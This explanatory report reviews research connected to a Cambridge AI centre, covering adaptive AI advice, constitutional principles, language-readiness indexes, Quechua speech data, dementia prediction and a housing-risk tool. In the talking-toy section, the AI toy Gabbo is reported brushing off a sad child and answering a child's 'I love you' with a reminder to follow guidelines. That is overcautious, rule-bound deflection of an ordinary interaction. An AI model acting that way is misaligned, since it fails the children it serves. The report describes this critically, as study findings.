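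The researchers then recruited 80 people online. Thirty of them each identified the animals in 100 pictures, with only five people assigned to each version of the experiment. The researchers had corrupted some of the pictures so that the AI model was reliable on deer and cats, while the summary of human answers was reliable on horses and frogs. In the last ten trials, people using the better version of Modiste made significantly fewer mistakes than every other group.

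The other 50 people each answered 60 questions on biology, computer science, elementary mathematics and US foreign policy, and their only support was OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003. People using Modiste did better than people working alone, but on average no better than people who always saw the model's answers. Personalisation clearly helped in the experiment that the researchers had designed to require it. In this more natural experiment, its advantage was that results varied less from person to person.

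The language model is also outdated. Modiste often learned to hide the model's answers to mathematics questions because the model was weak at elementary mathematics. Current models are far better at it, so showing the answer would probably work better than hiding it on many more questions.

CHIA describes Bhatt's laboratory as routing people to "appropriate" support. The main method counts only mistakes, though which support is appropriate could also depend on its cost. In an appendix, Bhatt and colleagues leave experts in each field to set the cost of each form of support. A simple way to include it would be to minimise r_A(x) + λc_A, where r_A(x) is the risk of error with support A, c_A is the cost of that support and λ sets how much cost matters compared with mistakes. For example, if asking a senior radiologist reduced the risk of error from 10% to 8% but took half an hour, the algorithm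 could estimate the reduction, but somebody would have to decide whether it was worth the time. The patient and the hospital manager might disagree.

Modiste could reduce overreliance by withholding advice that a person doesn't need. The study didn't test this directly, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that blind reliance on wrong advice can still cause serious problems. Participants also found out after every answer whether they and the advice had been right, so they could quickly learn when to distrust it. A doctor may not find out for months, if ever. Modiste is also designed only to prevent immediate mistakes. If an AI is nearly always right, Modiste will nearly always show its answer, even if the person slowly loses the ability to work without it. Ibrahim and colleagues warned about this loss of skill in 2025, and a system that caused it would fail the "partnership" standard.

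Modiste also uses people's mistakes to infer what help they need, rather than having them say what they want. This may well be more accurate, but it gives them less control over the system than Sadek's workshops would.

### Written principles and what models learn from them

Developers can't give a large language model a flowchart for every conversation, so some write general principles instead. In Constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic, an AI uses a "constitution" of such principles to judge possible replies, and developers then train the model to prefer the replies judged better. The principles could in theory come from co-design, so it matters whether models follow them.

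*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies this question. Yara Kyrychenko is an associate fellow of CHIA, but the researchers did the work at Nokia Bell Labs in Cambridge, which also helped fund it.

The researchers collected 185 principles from AI research, psychology and public suggestions, and rewrote each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". They took 1,800 conversations from existing datasets, each with two possible replies, one of which had been marked as preferred, mostly by people. For each principle, a small language model, Llama-3-8B, picked the reply that better fitted the principle. The researchers checked how often its choice matched the preferred reply, but did not ask people what they thought of the principles themselves.

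On average, the principles matched human preferences 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Principles with positive wording, such as "most reliable", did better than those with negative wording, such as "least unreliable". The researchers describe positive principles as 27% more likely to match human preferences, but this is an increase in the odds, which would raise a 57% chance of matching to about 63%. Principles about behaviour also did slightly better than principles about character. When the conversations were about being helpful, the best match, at 68.5%, was one of the vaguest principles, which was to choose the better answer.

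The researchers then trained one version of a small model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and another on 15 of them. They compared each version with the original model on 300 requests, again using Llama-3-8B as the judge. The version trained on all 58 won 62.7% of comparisons on avoiding aggression, but only 34.3% on respecting human rights and 24.7% on putting humanity first. Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models follow specific, negative rules more easily than positive, abstract ones. There are exceptions, such as the principle on ethical sensitivity, which was worded negatively but had the lowest score of all.

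Averaged over all the principles, the trained model won only 45.5% of comparisons with the original model, so the judge rated it slightly worse at following its constitution. Yet it did better on separate safety tests. Its score for resisting "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, rose from 0.45 to 0.58, and the version with 15 principles reached 0.68. Both versions also refused fewer harmless requests. Perhaps the judge was unreliable, or the training improved behaviour in ways largely unrelated to the wording of individual principles. Larger and newer models may well follow abstract principles much better, so these percentages may not apply to them.

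One principle, caution about medical advice, matched the preferred replies only 51.3% of the time, little better than guessing, but the trained model won 62% of comparisons on it. A developer can therefore train a model to follow a rule that barely predicts which replies people prefer. Such a rule may still be right, because people who want a confident diagnosis from a chatbot may be safer without one.

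### Behaviour in use, and who decides

None of these studies shows that taking part in design changes how an AI system behaves in use. Sadek involved people in design, but the survey measured opinions of a prototype. Bhatt and colleagues measured real decisions, but the participants took no part in the design. Kyrychenko and colleagues measured how models behaved after training, but took their principles from existing documents.

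A better test would give several teams the same brief and the same language model, and have only some of them design with users. For the surgery's chatbot, researchers could compare how many patients got a suitable appointment, how many gave up, and whether any private messages reached anyone without the patient's consent. Designing with users would probably make more difference to what developers can enforce in ordinary software, such as who can read a message, than to how a language model words its replies.

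Even a successful test would not settle who decides when values conflict. In Sadek's workshops the group tries to reach agreement, but Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't fully deal with value conflicts or with differences in power between participants. A patient, for example, may find it hard to argue with a doctor in the same room. The team builds the chatbot after the workshops, and nothing in the framework stops the team from dropping a requirement that turns out to be expensive.

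Voting could include many more people, but it also leaves the decision with the developers. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, in which the public voted on rules for a model and researchers then selected, grouped and rewrote them before training. The researchers needed to do this to get a usable constitution, but it gave them a good deal of influence over what the public's rules meant.

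*Living constitutions* (2026) applies constitutional theory to this problem for "sovereign" AI models, roughly those that a country controls for itself. It argues that the designers of an AI constitution have to settle questions of authority, rights and legitimacy, and borrows the idea that a constitution should adapt as circumstances and values change. On this account, one advantage of written principles is that people can read and dispute them.

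A surgery could do something similar on a small scale. Before the workshops start, it could agree to give patients the final say on who reads their messages and doctors the final say on which symptoms need urgent care. It could also publish every request it turned down and explain why. The surgery would still control the chatbot, but patients would know when the surgery had overruled them and could object.

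## Results in language technology, health and education

If human-inspired AI is worth pursuing, it should eventually outperform ordinary machine learning on some practical task. CHIA's work on language, health and education gives some chance to check this, although none of the studies was designed to compare the two approaches.

### Which languages are ready for AI

The centre wants people in underserved regions to shape AI as well as benefit from it, according to CHIA's *AI for Global Development*. The centre's main language project is EQUATE, which Anna Korhonen leads from the Language Technology Lab. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are low-resource, meaning they have too little digital text or speech for standard AI training methods to work well.

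Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, using archived copies of the site from 2020 to 2025. The language ranked 100th by number of models has roughly an eighth as many as the one ranked 10th. Beyond about rank 116, the number falls nearly 50-fold for a tenfold drop in rank. Nearly all the languages ranked above that point are official languages of a state or an international body. Languages with more speakers do not always have more models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many as Igbo, with about 31 million.

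Occhini and colleagues conclude that the gap is widening exponentially. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom gained about four. The absolute gap is certainly growing, but the relative gap is less clear, because a language that goes from two models to six has tripled its supply. The researchers acknowledge that the count measures effort, not quality. It also leaves out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. CHIA (2026) describes the spread of language AI as "hype-driven". A simpler explanation, which the paper also mentions, is that developers can train one model in hundreds of languages at once, whereas people buy mobile phones one by one.

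The researchers then gave each language a readiness score based on 29 features in three groups. The groups cover AI resources such as text collections, digital infrastructure such as internet access, and social and economic conditions such as education. Sixty experts ranked the features by importance, and their rankings set the weights. The researchers rescaled most features to between 0.01 and 1 and combined those in each group as a weighted product, G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × …, where x is a feature, w is its weight and the weights add up to 1. The overall score is the cube root of G₁ × G₂ × G₃, with a penalty for languages that lack certain yes-or-no features, which seem to be official status and a Bible translation.

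Because the group scores are multiplied, two strong groups can't fully make up for a weak one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give an overall score of 0.43, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary average. This seems right, since a good text collection isn't much use to people who can't get online.

More than a thousand languages that AI does not yet serve well had the foundations for language technology. Of these, 597, mostly in Africa and Asia, had fewer than three models or other language technologies. Such a list could help a funder choose which new languages to support.

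A funder can't learn from the index whether speakers want the technology. Occhini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only direct work with speakers can establish demand. According to CHIA, Korhonen's closing keynote at EMNLP 2026, a major conference on language technology, explored how language AI could serve the global majority better by starting with the needs of language communities. The index starts with feasibility, so it can only be part of that approach.

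### Quechua, and the case against more data

Elwin Huaman, a research engineer at CHIA, grew up speaking Quechua in Nuñoa in southern Peru, according to Cambridge Language Sciences' *Elwin Huaman*. CHIA says Huaman's work aims to help speakers build language technology "on their own terms". The main published results are from Huaman's time at the University of Innsbruck, so they aren't CHIA's.

*Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (Huaman, Huaman and colleagues, 2025) describes adding Puno Quechua to Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech. The team translated about a quarter of the website and uploaded 2,065 sentences, which volunteers read aloud and other volunteers checked. They also wrote 40 questions about food and farming for people to answer freely, partly because speakers are less likely to switch into Spanish on those subjects. Fourteen people recorded 12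 hours of speech. The 17 Quechua languages on the site had 191 hours in total, from 238 people.

Expensive internet access and limited digital skills kept others from taking part. Common Voice releases its recordings under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose, so a company could build a product from the volunteers' voices and owe them nothing. Huaman and colleagues want communities to understand this before they record, and suggest looking at licences that would give those communities a share of the benefits.

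Steven Bird, who works on language technology at Charles Darwin University in Australia, doubts that collecting data will solve the problem. In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis* (2026), he argues that languages are dying because their speakers face persecution and displacement, which language technology doesn't stop. Most people are multilingual and already find information and earn a living using one or more of a few dozen widely shared languages. Among languages other than the most widely spoken, 90% have no standard writing system, and Bird thinks there will never be enough data to build robust models for them.

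The Quechua paper contains good evidence for Bird's political argument. The share of people in the Puno region who spoke Quechua fell from 87% in 1940 to 38% in 2007, long before chatbots could have contributed. If parents stop speaking Quechua to their children because Spanish leads to better jobs, a Quechua chatbot probably won't change their minds. It could still help people who speak Quechua now, especially those who aren't comfortable in Spanish. Occhini and colleagues cite a UNESCO figure that 40% of the world's population lacks access to education in a language they speak or understand, so evidently not everyone understands the widely shared languages.

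The two sides disagree less about data than they seem to. About a thousand of the 6,003 languages are ready, which leaves about 5,000 that aren't, and Bird is mostly talking about those. But "never" assumes that future methods will need as much data as present ones. A system that learned to talk as efficiently as a child would be a major success for human-inspired AI, and low-resource languages would be the obvious place to try it.

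EQUATE consists of statistics and a survey of experts, and includes no theory of how people learn languages. In the Quechua project, volunteers contributed their time and speakers contributed their knowledge of what other speakers would talk about. Both were essential for collecting the recordings, but nobody has yet shown that recordings collected this way produce a better speech system than the same number of hours collected in another way.

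### Predicting dementia

CHIA hopes AI will improve diagnosis, treatment and early detection, according to its *AI for Health*. Zoe Kourtzi's dementia research is probably the strongest example from anyone connected to the centre, though her laboratory belongs to the Department of Psychology.

Many older people have mild cognitive impairment, meaning their memory or thinking is worse than normal for their age. Some develop Alzheimer's disease and others stay as they are. In *Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction*, Lee, Vaghari and colleagues (2024) trained a model to distinguish these two groups using a memory test, a general test of thinking and a brain scan showing how much grey matter remained around the memory areas. The training data came from 410 patients in an American research study, 120 of whom developed Alzheimer's within three years.

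The model learns a prototype, or typical case, for each of the two groups. It measures how far a new patient is from each prototype: d = (x − p)ᵀΛ(x − p), where x is the patient's results, p is the prototype and Λ is a table of learned weights. The table shows how much each test matters and how the tests interact, so a doctor can look up what led to a prediction. The patient's position relative to the "stable" prototype also gives a risk index. An index below 0 means the patient is probably stable, 0 to 1 means slow decline and above 1 means rapid decline.

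The model was right about 82% of the time in the American data, while logistic regression, a simpler and older method, was right 73% of the time. However, when Lee and colleagues measured how well each method ranked patients by risk, the scores were 0.84 and 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. Much of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the cutoff each method used to separate the groups. The brain scan also added little, since the two paper tests alone gave 80% accuracy.

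The better evidence comes from ordinary memory clinics, where patients are more varied than in research studies. Lee and colleagues applied the model to 272 patients in the UK and 605 in Singapore. They had follow-up records for 387 of the Singapore patients who did not have Alzheimer's at the start. Within three years, 0.5% of those classified by the model as stable developed the disease, compared with 19% of the slow group and 41% of the rapid group. The doctors' own categories separated patients less well, with Alzheimer's developing in 3% of those they considered normal, 12% of those with mild impairment and 31% of those with moderate impairment. The UK clinics had no follow-up records yet, so the model's predictions have been tested in clinic patients only in Singapore.

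### A second look at a failed drug trial

Kourtzi's group then applied a version of the model to AMARANTH, a drug trial that had already failed. The trial tested lanabecestat, which was meant to reduce beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. It enrolled about 2,200 patients, according to *Turning failure into success*. The trial ended early because the drug lowered amyloid without slowing cognitive decline.

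Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025) suspected that many patients in the AMARANTH trial had been too ill to benefit from treatment. In *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency in the AMARANTH Alzheimer's Disease*, they retrained the model on amyloid scans, grey matter and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, then used measurements from before treatment to divide 1,354 of the patients into slow and rapid decliners. Among the slow decliners, patients on the higher dose got worse 46% more slowly than those on placebo, as measured by CDR-SOB, a rating of thinking and daily functioning. The rapid decliners didn't benefit, and neither did patients on the lower dose.

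The 46% figure is puzzling because the slow decliners' scores worsened by 34% on the drug and 77% on placebo, which would make the decline 56% slower. The same calculation does reproduce the researchers' figure of 39% for another test, ADAS-Cog13, which was the trial's primary outcome, the measure its designers had chosen in advance to judge the drug. The difference between drug and placebo on that test could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.37).

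A re-analysis like this is weaker than a new trial mainly because the researchers had several chances to find a significant result. They compared two doses in two groups of patients on two cognitive tests, making eight comparisons. If the drug did nothing and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one reached p < 0.05. They aren't fully independent, so the real chance is somewhat lower. A standard correction for eight comparisons would require p < 0.006, and the CDR-SOB result had p = 0.016. The effect size and test statistic also imply that this comparison included only about 90 patients, probably because few had completed two years when the trial stopped.

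The researchers trained the model on different patients and sorted the trial's patients by their condition before treatment, so they couldn't have adjusted the groups to suit the result. In a separate test, the drug's effect over time also differed significantly between slow and rapid decliners. The result makes medical sense, because newer drugs that remove amyloid also seem to work best early in the disease.

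Another of their findings is less convincing. By the end, 60% of the slow decliners on placebo had moved into the rapid group, compared with 33% of those on the higher dose. Amyloid makes up about half of the model's score, and the drug lowers amyloid whether or not it protects memory, so a difference like this was almost inevitable.

Vaghari and colleagues calculate that a new trial of slow decliners would need only 82 patients in each arm, compared with 762 if it included everyone. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* argues that selecting patients this way could make trials much cheaper. The saving is probably an overestimate, since effects picked out after a trial tend to shrink when retested. Four of the seven authors work for AstraZeneca, which helped develop lanabecestat and would gain from cheaper trials. By these estimates, a small new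 trial of slow decliners, with CDR-SOB named in advance as the main outcome, would settle whether the effect is real.

The dementia model applies ordinary machine learning well. It compares a patient with typical cases, which the researchers present as a way to make predictions accurate and easy to inspect. An experienced doctor does something a little similar, but the researchers don't describe the model as a copy of medical thinking. Their knowledge of psychology and neuroscience helped them choose what to measure. It is less clear how much patients value a model they can inspect. In the University of Cambridge's *AI can be good for our health and wellbeing*, Kourtzi reported that patients ask only whether an MRI machine is safe and has met regulatory standards, not how it works, and that they feel the same way about AI.

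Anna Moore's Child and Adolescent Data REsource is at an earlier stage. Children in England can wait up to two years for specialist mental health care and then learn that they don't qualify. Moore, a psychiatrist, wants to combine health, school and other records to find those in greatest need sooner and direct the others to suitable help elsewhere. The records might include a teenager's drunken visit to A&E, which few teenagers would want a school or council to know about. But leaving such records out could hide warning signs that may only be visible when the records are combined. Moore's answer is to design the system with members of the public. Better predictions won't make treatment available, and ethicists have asked Moore what good it does to identify a child who then can't get it.

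### A talking toy

CHIA's education programme aims to support learning from early childhood onwards. Its best-known study found that toys using generative AI often failed to do this. Jenny Gibson, a co-director of the centre, and Emily Goodacre published the study in March 2026 as the first report of the "AI in the Early Years" project. They did the research at the Faculty of Education for The Childhood Trust, a children's poverty charity. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) describes it as the first systematic study of how these toys affect young children's development.

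The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 children, aged up to five, playing for the first time with Gabbo, a soft toy by Curio Interactive that holds conversations. They then interviewed each child and a parent, with a drawing activity to help the children talk. They also surveyed early-years educators, and held focus groups and workshops with educators and 19 leaders of children's charities. In the survey, 69% of educators said their sector needed more guidance on AI, and nearly half didn't know where to find reliable safety information. The University doesn't say how many educators replied, so it's hard to know how reliable these percentages are.

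Gabbo was poor at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It handled children's feelings worse. When another three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, said it was a happy little bot and suggested they keep having fun. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it reminded the child to follow the guidelines. The toy also mistook parents' voices for the child's and ignored interruptions, which visibly frustrated several children.

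Some of these faults look easy to fix. Better speech recognition would reduce mishearing, and current language models can play along with an imaginary gift if their developers let them. Children's affection for the toy is much harder to handle. Some children hugged and kissed it, and the researchers worry that children will confide in it instead of in an adult. A toy that warmly replied "I love you too" would be better at conversation but might make this problem worse. Perhaps it should answer kindly and suggest telling a grown-up, but someone would have to test whether three-year-olds respond to that suggestion.

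The benefits of such toys are mostly unproven so far. Most parents and educators thought the toys could help children learn to communicate, and some parents were keen to buy one. The study didn't measure whether any child's language improved, which would have been hard to do from a first encounter.

Gibson and Goodacre recommend safety labels, clearer privacy policies and limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. They want manufacturers to test toys with children and consult child-protection specialists before selling the toys, and AI companies to control more tightly who can build on their models. They also advise parents to keep the toys in shared rooms and join in the play.

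A study of 14 children and one toy is a small basis for such large demands, but the researchers kept it small on purpose so that they could watch closely. A study of this size can still find common problems. A fault that affects one child in five has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once among 14 children, and one that affects one in ten has about a 77% chance. The study can't show how often the faults occur across the country, whether other toys share them, or whether they do lasting harm. It supports testing toys before sale much better than it would support banning them.

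The University's account includes no response from Curio. The Childhood Trust's *House of Commons Roundtable Discussion on AI Research* describes a later meeting about the findings. It lists LEGO and the government's product safety office among the participants, but not Curio.

This study did not produce an AI system that could be credited to human-inspired AI, but it relied mainly on knowledge of children. Gibson and Goodacre knew to look at pretend play because developmental psychologists consider it very important at that age. A standard chatbot test would probably not have included an imaginary present.

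### Social housing as a live test

Work is still under way on PRISM, a tool to help Cambridge City and South Cambridgeshire councils find social housing that is likely to become unsafe. CHIA's *New AI Project Helps Councils Identify Social Housing Risks Earlier* (2026) presents it as a possible blueprint for "human-inspired AI tools" that combine prediction with the knowledge of housing staff. Ramit Debnath, the centre's executive director, developed it with Ronita Bardhan of the Department of Architecture and others.

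According to ai@cam's *AI system could predict safety problems in social housing before they happen* (2026), the system will give each property a single risk score based on three kinds of data. Satellite images show where heat is escaping. Housing records cover construction, energy ratings, damp and past repairs. Tenant data include fuel poverty, rent arrears and the councils' logs of contact with tenants. Housing officers will see the results on a map and decide what to do.

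Peter Campbell, head of housing at South Cambridgeshire, gives the example of two identical houses with the same crack in a wall. The family in one is out all day, while the person next door is disabled and housebound. A model of the buildings would rank them equally, but with PRISM, someone should visit the second house first.

ai@cam's *PRISM* says the tool won't use identifiable information about tenants. But if one of two identical houses has a much higher score, an officer can probably guess that somebody vulnerable lives there, even with identifying details removed from the data. Debnath told Inside Housing that modelling a building is fairly straightforward and that the hard part is removing the risks around personal data. In a related exercise, ai@cam (2026) brought 26 Cambridgeshire residents together with the leaders of live council AI projects to help shape the projects' design.

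The contact logs could also skew the model's results, because they record who rings the council, and a tenant who has given up complaining may look safe. Officers who know the tenant might correct this, but only if they feel free to overrule the map. Such corrections would be a good argument for the centre's approach.

There are no results yet. South Cambridgeshire District Council expects a proof of concept within 12 months, not a working service. The scoring is ordinary machine learning, so any human-inspired advantage would have to come from the tenant data or the officers' judgement. The councils could check this fairly cheaply by running the model with and without the tenant data, asking officers for their own list of the homes most at risk, and seeing which of the three best predicted the following winter's emergencies.
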